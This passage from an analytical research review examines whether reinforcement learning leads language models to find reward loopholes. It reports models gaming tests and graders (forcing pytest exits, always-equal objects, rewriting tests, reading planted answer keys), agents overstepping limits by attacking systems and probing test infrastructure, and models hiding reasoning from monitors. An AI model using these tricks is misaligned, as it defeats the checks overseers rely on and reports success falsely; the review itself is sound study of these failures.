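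The local reading predicts that training will exploit only reachable loopholes, which are those the current policy already hits often enough for training to reinforce. Most of the results fit this prediction, but some of the best-known ones are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Language models in small grid games

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned simple games from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) into text for language models. The games were designed to test for particular safety problems. The model receives a grid of text characters and a prompt that gives its symbol and four possible moves, but not the game's aim or what earns points. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games, with at most 50 steps per run.

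One game, Boat Race, is a small version of CoastRunners. The track is a ring of eight squares, four of which have clockwise arrows. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which uses the same game, gives the scoring rules. Each step subtracts 1 point, and entering an arrow square in the arrow's direction adds 3. The hidden reward is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of counterclockwise moves. A policy can therefore collect points without making progress around the track by stepping on and off the same arrow.

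Models of all four sizes learned to do this. At 7B and 14B, the observed reward settled at about +22 and the hidden reward ended near 0. Çağatan and Zhao write that training never sampled the better policy of completing laps, which they value at about +50. But that figure is the hidden reward, which the policy never receives. In observed reward, two steps of the loop earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, while a lap of eight steps earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Both come to half a point per step, or 25 points in a full run. A much larger model that completed laps without training on the game earned 48 points of hidden reward and 24 of observed reward.

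Two routes in Boat Race gave about the same reward, and training settled on the one that was easier to reach, as the model of Rad and colleagues predicts.

Scores before training suggest that the models were already close to the loop. The untrained models averaged between −36 and −24 in observed reward. A 50-step run loses 50 points, so these averages correspond to roughly five to nine rewarded arrow entries per run, compared with about 24 in the trained loop. Hidden reward before training was slightly higher than observed reward at every model size, and Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reinforcement learning produced the later gap between the two. That is true of the complete loop, but the untrained models were already making the rewarded move several times a run, and training mainly had to get them to repeat it.

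Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models fail because they start out competent, so they pursue the nearest reward before exploring. Competence can't be the whole explanation, because *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* reports that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent also discovers the loop on its own when trained on the observed reward.

### A missed reward on the island

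Another of the games, Island Navigation, is better evidence about how far training searches. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without walking into the water. The observed and hidden rewards are the same, so there is no loophole. Reaching the goal leaves the agent with about 45 points. Walking into the water ends the run, so the agent stops losing points for further steps.

The 1.5B, 3B and 7B models learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao judge from the trajectories that the models mistook it for the goal, probably because both end the episode. An episode that ends quickly loses a few points, while one spent wandering for 50 steps loses 50, so training reinforced the mistake. The 14B model learned to reach the goal in one training run but not in others.

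Here training missed a much higher reward. Under the same scoring rule, the goal was worth nearly 50 points more than the water, and the route wasn't hard to carry out, since four larger models scored between 44 and 46 with no training on the game. If outcome reward produced a wide search that kept the best route, training should have settled on the goal. But GRPO compared only the runs that the policy produced, in groups of four. If a policy reaches the goal in 1 percent of its runs, only about 4 percent of such groups contain a success. The untrained 14B model averaged −2.1 points, which is what we would expect if it walked into the water after about two steps. Larger groups might have included the goal more often, so the result is evidence against a wide search by this training procedure at this scale, not by reinforcement learning in general.

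The same models did learn to reach the goal in Distributional Shift, a game where they have to get past lava. At first they walked into the lava and scored about −52. Falling into the lava scored about as low as wandering until time ran out, so training may have succeeded here because there was no way to fail with only a small penalty.

In the last game, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a square where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the runs. The designers want the agent to always take the longer route, so the hidden reward subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. At 7B, two of three training runs ended with an observed reward of about +25 and a hidden reward of about +10. A policy that always takes the shortcut would produce the same 15-point gap, because it would avoid the observed penalty in half the runs.

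At 14B the gap was again 15, but both scores were 15 points higher. A policy would gain exactly that much by taking the long route when the supervisor is present and the shortcut when it is absent. Çağatan and Zhao describe the 14B result as the same failure with a narrower gap, but judging by the scores, the larger model seems to have learned a second route and used each where it earned more reward. If so, this is a small sign that larger models reach more of the available reward, including reward that designers don't want them to pursue.

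### Remedies that added no new successes

Çağatan and Zhao tried several standard ways to get a policy to explore. On Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation, they replaced GRPO with a method that compares individual actions taken from the same situation, so that useful steps in a bad run could still earn credit. The models still settled on the same behavior. On Absent Supervisor, they also prompted the model to visit unexplored areas and let it see its last ten moves instead of two. The model explored more at first but converged on the shortcut after finding it.

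They also gave the policy an entropy bonus, which rewards it for spreading its probability over more possible words. A small bonus made no difference in the three games where training had gone wrong, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao point out that such a bonus varies individual words, whereas finding another route requires sticking with an unusual plan for many steps.

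The failure on Absent Supervisor is less informative than it seems, because using the shortcut when nobody is watching earns the most observed reward, so more exploration should lead a model to it. Island Navigation is a fairer test, because better exploration would have helped there. Finer credit assignment didn't help, since it can only redistribute credit among runs the policy has already tried.

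### Exploits that models can find but rarely try

*Investigating reward hacking* describes djinn, a testbed built by the research group EleutherAI with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checking program, and a secure checker supplies the hidden reward. The easiest exploits are trivial, such as inserting a certain string as a comment. In a harder one, the checker computes the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the submitted code, so the code can swap in inputs whose answers it knows. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, that could in principle let a model deduce the exploit.

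The team mostly trained the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. They tried single and repeated attempts, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one reported run, the gap between the flawed and secure scores grew about five times more slowly than the model learned to earn reward. That gap overstates the hacking, because many of the programs that contributed to it were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed checker missed.

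The exception was training with a prompt that explicitly told the models to look for exploits. The prompt doesn't change the exploits or their rewards, but it makes the policy much more likely to try them. The models were evidently able to find at least some of the exploits but weren't in the habit of looking. A search driven by reward alone should have produced that habit without the prompt, so the result favors the view that training settles on loopholes close to existing behavior.

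EleutherAI then compared model families using imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The team fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find these unfamiliar exploits, with both finding about 35 percent when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5 percent.

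EleutherAI suspects that this difference explains Qwen's slow learning and planned to switch to GPT-OSS for that reason. The comparison shows that two models with similar abilities can have very different starting points, which should matter much more under the local reading than under the search reading. It doesn't establish that GPT-OSS would learn to hack faster from reward. The fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, but Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to find one held-out exploit, replacing mock functionality, only after fine-tuning.

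### Supplying the loophole before training

If models fail to learn a hack because they rarely try it at first, hacking should appear once researchers raise that initial rate without changing the reward. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took this approach by giving models knowledge of loopholes in their testing environment before reinforcement learning. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta repeated the approach with four open models of 7B to 14B parameters in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026).

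Hu and colleagues used three tricks against pytest, a common Python testing program. One stops the tests early with a code that signals success. Another returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so it always matches the right answer. The third adds a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed. A stricter evaluator, which the models never trained on, blocks all three.

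In one version of the experiment, the system prompt described the tricks. In the other, the researchers trained the models on synthetic documents containing facts about the testing environment, then gave them ordinary instruction training. The later prompts in that version didn't mention hacking. The models in both versions then went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with a reward for passing the flawed tests and a smaller formatting requirement.

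After reinforcement learning, all four models regularly put this knowledge to use. With the tricks in the prompt, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose while the pass rate on the strict ones stayed near zero. Prompts that forbade hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. Hacking also emerged in all four models in the document version. An indirect control suggests that the documents and the reinforcement learning both contributed. Hu and colleagues showed other coding agents the work of models that had received only one of the two, and those agents picked up almost no hacks.

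The models settled on different tricks. After reading the documents, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B favored stopping the tests early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B favored the configuration file. The reward was the same for every trick, so the difference probably came from the models. The Qwen models also learned a trick beyond the three the researchers had supplied, which was to write the answers to particular test cases into their programs. That trick is an old one, though, and a coding model could easily have encountered it before.

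### What reinforcement learning adds to a few bad examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model might learn about loopholes by accident, rather than through deliberate interventions such as prompts and documents about them. In its task, a model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number using each of the given numbers once. The model can edit two files, one with the problem and its answer and the other with the test. It earns the observed reward if the test passes, so it can solve the problem, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The hidden reward checks the expression against the original problem.

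Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, with the same loophole and the same reward for each. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the loophole. The other six got better at the arithmetic.

They then took the models that had not learned to hack and trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only the examples that passed the test, as developers commonly do. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so about 1.2 percent of the examples contained hacks. After this training, the models still hacked at a rate close to zero, but reinforcement learning then raised the rate in most of them within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked more than 96 percent of the time in the final evaluation.

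A control shows that the bad demonstrations caused the change. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model got better at arithmetic, solving about 78 percent of the problems. So the demonstrations supplied a rare behavior, and the reward made it dominant.

The share of examples containing hacks also mattered. In sets of 2,000 examples, hacking began later when 5 percent contained hacks than when 10 or 20 percent did. Llama 3.2-3B had stayed below 20 percent hacking after the 1.2 percent contamination, but reached about 80 percent at each of these higher shares. Llama 3.1-8B hardly hacked after exposure to the original contaminated examples. The examples seem to put a loophole within reach of many models without guaranteeing that they will use it.

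The two routes to hacking also led to different hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the bad examples, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned from reinforcement alone, always changed the target to match an expression it could compute. A model already has to edit the problem file to enter its answer, so changing a number there is probably a smaller step than rewriting the test. Khalifa and colleagues credit the examples with teaching a particular method, but the two models also differ in size, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

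One result is harder to explain on the local reading. The researchers gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from the benchmark HumanEval, with some of the tests visible. The share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions that relied on hacks, such as copying values from the visible tests, rose from 3 percent before any of this training to 38 percent after it. Training on the arithmetic task had mostly reinforced rewriting the test, so something broader than that trick must have carried over to the new problems. Another language model judged which solutions were hacks and agreed only moderately to substantially with human judges, but its errors are unlikely to account for such a large increase.

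### The dispute over what training can reach

Mathematics and programming provide more evidence on whether training can go beyond the initial policy. The question there is about honest solutions rather than loopholes, but the mechanism is the same.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A large k shows which problems a model can solve if it gets many tries.

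The trained models did better in single attempts, but the initial models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning as the number of attempts per problem rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on one mathematics benchmark, a 32B model solved about 9 percent more of the problems before training than after it. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) steadily fell, as training made some solutions more reliable and lost others.

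On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, the initial model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues then measured how likely the initial model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found that they resembled the answers it was already most likely to give, though this analysis used only two problems. A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one benchmark, the initial model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to pass a full set of programming tests.

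By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions did better than its initial version at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that such imitation can introduce new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mostly selects among those the model already has.

Two studies from 2026 support this conclusion on a smaller scale. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, repeated the comparison with Qwen3-14B on 30 problems, allowing 64 attempts at each. The initial model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the initial model missed. A difference of one problem is too small to show that training narrowed the model's abilities, but there is no sign that training expanded them either. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model, when limited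 to its single most likely answer, got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. The paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning itself.

### Why pass@k is not the limit of training

A solution that never appears in 256 attempts may still appear during training, which can include far more runs. The table compares 256 attempts with a million training runs.

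| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 256 attempts | Expected successes in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% | 1 |

The last column assumes that the rate stays the same and all the runs go to similar problems. In Yue and colleagues' training runs, each problem usually got eight attempts at a time, so a solution that occurs once in 10,000 attempts was unlikely to appear. Giving each problem 32 attempts improved pass@k slightly, but the initial model still scored higher at large k.

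Some researchers reply that the training was too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, argue that prolonged training unlocks more diverse reasoning. Verma, who did not test such training, describes it as running more steps on a wider variety of tasks and periodically resetting the reference policy, so that the KL penalty penalizes distance from the improved policy instead of the original one. This would let a policy move a long way in stages. The local reading allows this as long as each stage starts from what the policy can already do.

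Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher's solutions to train models on problems where nearly every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they measured which problems a model could solve in 256 attempts, then trained it on solutions to ten that it could barely solve and ten just out of its reach. They then continued with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the initial models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

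This shows that the initial model's pass@256 is not a fixed ceiling, but the teacher's solutions make it weak evidence that outcome reward alone can exceed that ceiling. Like the recording in Montezuma's Revenge, those solutions put the policy where it could begin to succeed. The experiments in *RL Grokking Recipe* are a better counterexample to a fixed ceiling because they used a reward for partial success instead of a teacher. In both cases, though, researchers first had to make success more likely.

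If ordinary training makes rare solutions rarer, it may also eliminate rare exploits before they can spread. But the pass@k results may underestimate how easily training can reach an exploit that works on many problems, because it can spread from one problem to another, as in the runs of Deng and colleagues.

### From small models to frontier training

The experiments in which models failed to find loopholes mostly used models with 14B parameters or fewer, a single environment or a narrow set of tasks, and modest numbers of runs. Leading developers train much larger models on many more tasks. A more capable model probably knows more about testing software and can carry out longer exploits, so it can reach more loopholes from the start. More training runs also make rarer behavior more likely to appear.

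Training on more environments makes it more likely that the model will encounter a loophole it can reach, even if nothing else changes. Suppose 1 percent of environments contain such a loophole. A researcher who studies one environment will probably see no hacking, but a developer who trains on 1,000 should expect about ten with reachable loopholes. A habit learned in those ten may spread to others.

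Anthropic's experience shows that reachable loopholes are common enough at this scale to be a practical problem. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and it began to fall behind in filtering or fixing reward hacks and misconfigurations. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10 percent of those environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, so the share with an exploitable loophole was presumably lower.

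In February, Anthropic had also discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after the model began leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks whose prompts mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traces this habit to other training environments whose prompts did mention one. The habit could not have carried over this way in a study with a single environment.

Anthropic doesn't report how often its models used these loopholes before training reinforced them, so its account is compatible with the view that training settles on loopholes close to existing behavior. But it undermines the inference from small experiments that training rarely finds loopholes, because a loophole that an 8B model would be unlikely to try may be one that a frontier model commonly tries.

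Anthropic also deliberately trained a large model in 80 real environments with known loopholes. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues, summarizes the experiment and reports that the model learned to hack. This result is weak evidence about how widely training searches, because Anthropic chose environments that a model had already exploited in an earlier run or that reviewers had found to be hackable. It is more informative that, in simulated security tests, the starting model never launched an unauthorized attack, while the trained model attacked both internal and outside systems to obtain an answer key. Developers who had sampled the starting model in those tests, as the local reading recommends, would have seen no warning of the attacks.

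## Language-model agents that change route when the intended one fails

Language models now often work as agents that run a command, read the output and decide what to do next, sometimes for hours. Their parameters normally stay fixed during such a run. So if an agent tries the intended route, sees it fail and gets the result another way, the change comes from the trained policy. Blocking a learned route is a test for this kind of change. If a task is too hard to do honestly, the intended route is already blocked.

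Most reports of cheating agents show only that the agents cheated. If an agent opens an answer key in its first minute, before any other route has failed, it may just have a habit of opening answer keys. To show a change of route, a study has to establish that the agent tried the intended route and failed, or had good reason to think it hopeless, that the agent recognized this, and that it then tried something else in the same run.

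### Losing a practice game

In 2025, Palisade Research demonstrated an agent that beat a chess engine by tampering with the game's software. Gerson and Aditya, who later adapted the setup, point out that the agent could read in the game's program file that its opponent was Stockfish. Language models can identify Stockfish as an extremely strong engine, so an agent could predict a loss before moving a piece. The agent may have cheated because of that prediction, which did not require it to try the intended route first.

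Gerson and Aditya hid the opponent's code and let the agent find out for itself. They used chess and a simpler game, tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board with four in a row to win. The prompt told the agent to score as high as it could, with 10 points for a win and minus 1 for a draw or defeat. After a practice game, the agent played an official game in which it could also buy hints. Each hint gave it the best next move at a price the researchers set. The agent could win with paid help, cheat, or lose.

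In one experiment, the researchers varied whether the agent won or lost the practice game. After losing, OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-5 both bought more hints and cheated more often in the official tic-tac-toe game, whatever the price of a hint. When the intended route failed, the agents more often turned to another route in the same run, sometimes an honest one and sometimes not. Because the researchers controlled the result of the practice game, the comparison shows that failure itself contributed to the cheating.

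Telling an agent in the prompt that it had lost a practice game had less effect on GPT-5 than a real defeat, and little effect on o3. An agent that chose its route purely by the expected result should also have reacted to being told, unless it didn't believe the claim or couldn't tell from it how strong the opponent was.

A second experiment varied the number of points deducted for a hint, with 20 runs at each setting. As the deduction grew, o3, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro took fewer hints and cheated more. When a hint took away 11 points, a win with one hint left the agent at −1, the same as a defeat, and these three models almost never took one. Three weaker models often took hints even then. The stronger models adapted, without training, to a change in an action's value that they had only read about. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent requires this kind of adaptation.

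However, all three models often took hints when doing so deducted only a few points, although a successful cheat would have deducted none. An agent that had found the exploit and was only maximizing its score would never take a hint, so the models were not simply maximizing points. Gerson and Aditya suggest that something like a reluctance to cheat may weigh against the desire for points, but they did not establish any model's motives.

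The researchers also looked for the point in a run when the outcome was decided. They restarted each of four o3 runs 20 times from just before an action and 20 times from just after it, to see how much the action changed the chance of cheating. They tested whole actions because OpenAI gives outsiders only summaries of its models' reasoning and no way to restart that reasoning partway through. The action that most increased o3's chance of cheating was an attempt to read its opponent's code. The attempt always failed because the code was in a form o3 couldn't read, so o3 cheated more often afterwards without having learned anything useful.

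Gerson and Aditya could not explain this. A run that begins with inspecting files may tend to continue that way, which would be closer to a habit than a plan. o3 also chose between inspecting the code and starting the practice game before it had lost anything, so losing was not the only thing that led it to cheat. The pattern did not appear in GPT-5, and four runs are too few to establish how general it is in o3.

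### Cheating in the first response

METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, reports cheating in ordinary technical work in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Most of its examples come from o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program instead switched off a step that the scorer needed to measure the time, then found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. In another task, o3 replaced the function that graded its work with one that always reported success. The scorer couldn't use the first replacement because it was the wrong type, so o3 diagnosed the error and wrote a second one of the right type.

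In the second case, the agent persisted with a cheat after a setback, rather than turning to one because honest work had failed.

METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in at least 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR offers several possible reasons for the difference. The RE-Bench tasks may be harder, which would fit the idea that agents cheat when the intended route fails. But they also let the model see the entire scoring function, which makes cheating easier and may prompt the model to try it. The model also acted through different software on the two sets of tasks.

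METR recorded whether o3 described a plan to cheat in its first response to a task about making a training script run faster. Rogero reproduces the results, from 20 runs per prompt wording. With the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs. The figure was still 80 percent when the prompt added "Please do not cheat," and 70 percent when the prompt asked o3 not to reward hack. It was 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had likely intended, but that is only three more runs than with the original prompt.

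So in most of these runs o3 planned to cheat before it had tried anything else. It may have judged from the description that cheating would score better, which would be choice by outcome, or it may have learned to respond this way to tasks with a visible scorer. In at least one of METR's examples, o3 understood what people wanted. When METR asked whether its plan to exploit the graphics task matched the user's intentions, o3 answered "no" all ten times.

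### An answer key that the prompt does not mention

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured how often agents cheat and when. Terminal Bench is a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The researchers added a folder to each task containing the official solution and the tests that would grade the agent's work. They also installed monitors that recorded any access to these files, so no human or other model had to judge whether a run looked dishonest. The monitors miss every other kind of cheating, so the true rates could be higher.

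Five agents did the tasks under five versions of the prompt, each revealing more about the planted shortcut than the one before. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which the agent opened the files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Don't access solution or test files | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
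| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

The first column probably overstates the dishonesty. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the note they print only explains what the files are for. Without a warning, an agent could reasonably take them for reference material. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

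The second column best matches the situation of a developer who knows that loopholes exist but not what they are. A general request to avoid unintended solutions roughly halved the rate in four models but did not lower it in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run, Gemini flagged using the official solution as possibly the forbidden exploit, then classified it as valid problem-solving. More specific warnings mostly worked better, but a developer can give them only for loopholes that someone has already noticed.

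Roth and colleagues then looked at when agents cheated in the runs with the general warning. Agents cheated more on harder tasks, as one would expect if they turn to the answer key when honest work goes badly. But half of the first offenses came in the first quarter of the run, and most came in the first half, so many of them may not have been responses to failure. The timing doesn't settle the matter, because the first quarter of a long run leaves room for a serious attempt, and an agent may recognize a hopeless task quickly. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to come across the folder.

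Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports the link between task difficulty and cheating. Its tasks include shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and 13 leading models took them at rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. According to Rogero, a key result is that models that behave well on the standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

In one run that Roth and colleagues print, the agent tried a legitimate route, noticed that it was failing and found another. Claude Opus 5 had to recover the password of an archive and was working through a long list of candidates. When it saw that this would take hours, it opened the official solution to find the method and copied it. The prompt had warned it not to exploit an information leak, but it justified the copying by saying that learning the method was different from taking the answer. A single excerpt can't show how common this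 behavior is.

The researchers also ran four of the models on two other benchmarks for cheating. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so no program that follows the instructions can pass. The models still passed 78 to 100 percent of the tasks by writing code to fit the faulty tests. In EvilGenie, they cheated in at most 2 percent of cases. GLM-5.2 cheated more than the other three on the planted folder but less than the others on ImpossibleBench.

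The high rates on ImpossibleBench show that current models readily use a dishonest route when no honest one can succeed, but the differences between the tests suggest that they don't use every such route equally. If each model had a single tendency to take whatever route works, its rank on one test should roughly predict its rank on another, but the ranks change. Roth and colleagues call catering to contradictory tests a reflex in capable coding models, and several reflexes of different strengths would explain the changing ranks better than a general search for any route that works.

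### After someone closes a shortcut

An agent can also change from one dishonest route to another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers the institute's security tests, in which models have to find hidden text in a simulated computer system without leaving the permitted area. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to break the rules. Models often used several methods during an evaluation, and sometimes more than one in a single run.

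AISI had set up one task incorrectly, making it impossible. The model kept looking for other ways to succeed, and eventually tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI describes this as a stand-out case, so it is weak evidence of how the model behaves in a typical run.

The models' reasoning doesn't reliably show why they switched routes. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning, and that some considered whether an action was cheating and then went ahead. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. A model may notice a failure and act on it without writing about it, so the absence of a written plan isn't evidence that it switched without deliberating.

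In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tried to prevent shortcuts by forbidding them. He gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three prompts and had all 1,518 runs checked individually. Strict instructions, including a list of banned behaviors, cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent of runs. The remaining cheating involved less searching the web for published solutions and more probing of the test's infrastructure.

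This shift could occur even if no agents found a new route after the old one closed, although it looks as if they did. Suppose that 28 of every 100 runs originally cheated by web search and 5 by probing. If the instructions stopped most of the searches but didn't affect the probing, probing would become the main form of cheating even though no agent had changed its method. Showing substitution would require a rise in the number of runs that probed, not just in probing's share of the cheating. Four models did cheat more under a stricter prompt, so the instructions did not have a uniform effect.

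Rogero gives a case that is harder to explain this way. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. An agent that only repeated a practiced sequence would have stopped or kept issuing the blocked command. But the other commands were different ways to do the same thing, and a competent programmer whose command fails will try a variant whether or not the purpose is honest.

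Models can also change route during training. METR cites 2025 work at OpenAI, by Bowen Baker and others, on training models against cheating that a monitor had detected. The models sometimes kept cheating in ways that were harder for the monitor to see. The modest search reading predicts this, since developers penalized one route and further training led to another. But the new route may have differed little from the old one. Rogero describes models that kept cheating but obscured the reasoning that had given them away, which requires hardly any change in behavior beyond what the model writes.

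The most serious known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), an account of an inquiry carried out with METR, reports that the agents were trying to get the test's scorer to accept their cheats.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

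Researchers need to compare a model with its earlier version to find out how much of this behavior comes from reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this with the four pairs in which the later model cheated 32 to 170 percent more often.

The models were tested in eight settings, three of which involve coding or working with files. In two of these, the model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. In the third, it has to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The other five settings resemble office work or exams. In these, the model can record an invalid sale to reach its quota, send a rating link only to friendly customers, hide an email that recommends replacing it, pick a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well, or choose a misaligned action that carries a high reward.

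In several settings the intended route is bound to fall short. For example, the valid sales never add up to the quota. In the programming settings, the model gets three attempts and sees every test result after each one, so it can write a correct program, watch it fail the faulty test, and then change it to produce the wrong answer. By default it can also give up. These programming settings nearly test whether models change route after a failure, but the published results record whether the final program passed and don't separate models that switched after a failure from models that wrote code to fit the faulty test from the start.

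The pairs are still the closest thing to a test of what reward itself contributes. When one developer's model cheats more than another's, the cause could be the text they learned from, their size or almost any other difference in how the companies made them. The second model in each pair started out as the first, so any difference between them came from the later training. Average cheating across the pairs rose in seven of the eight settings. The average relative increase was 301 percent in the coding settings, which most resembled the training, and 43 percent in the others.

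But the later training changed more than the tendency to cheat. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to have a chance to cheat, so part of the increase reflects greater ability. Some of the later models had also trained with reward models on a wider range of tasks. In the OLMo pair, the second stage included training on preferences between answers as well as reinforcement learning, and the earlier model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two reinforcement-trained models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. This pair had the smallest increase, as one would expect if the earlier model had picked up some of the tendency to cheat through imitation. Among the other pairs, the smallest increase is 56 percent.

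There is no comparison with a model trained for just as long on rewards without loopholes. If this training alone also increased cheating, that would support the idea that outcome reward itself leads models to search for routes to the reward.

Another difference within the pairs is that the later models write out long reasoning before they answer. If they found exploits by thinking through alternatives, more reasoning should lead to more cheating. To test this, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six reasoning models at low and high effort. All six cheated more often overall at high effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error, and every model cheated less at high effort in at least one setting. Two Claude models cheated at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other level. Deliberation seems to account for some of the cheating, but much of it evidently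 needs very little thought.

### Current rates

In December 2026, news reports said that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The claim comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests kept by the security company Gray Swan. It measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds results for more models and explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

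| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures compare models and do not show a trend over time. Some successors do cheat much less than their predecessors, most clearly Opus 5.5 compared with Opus 5. The Gemini 4 models also cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash is Google's line of smaller, faster models, so age isn't the only difference. The margins of error are also wide, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5.

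The strongest models are at the top of this table, which is not what we would expect if outcome reward steadily made more capable models better at cheating and they acted on it. AISI likewise found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating in its security tests, and concluded that training details, including training for good behavior, matter a great deal. Rogero's survey of other benchmarks found mixed results. Developers can evidently reduce the cheating that reward encourages, at least in tests like these.

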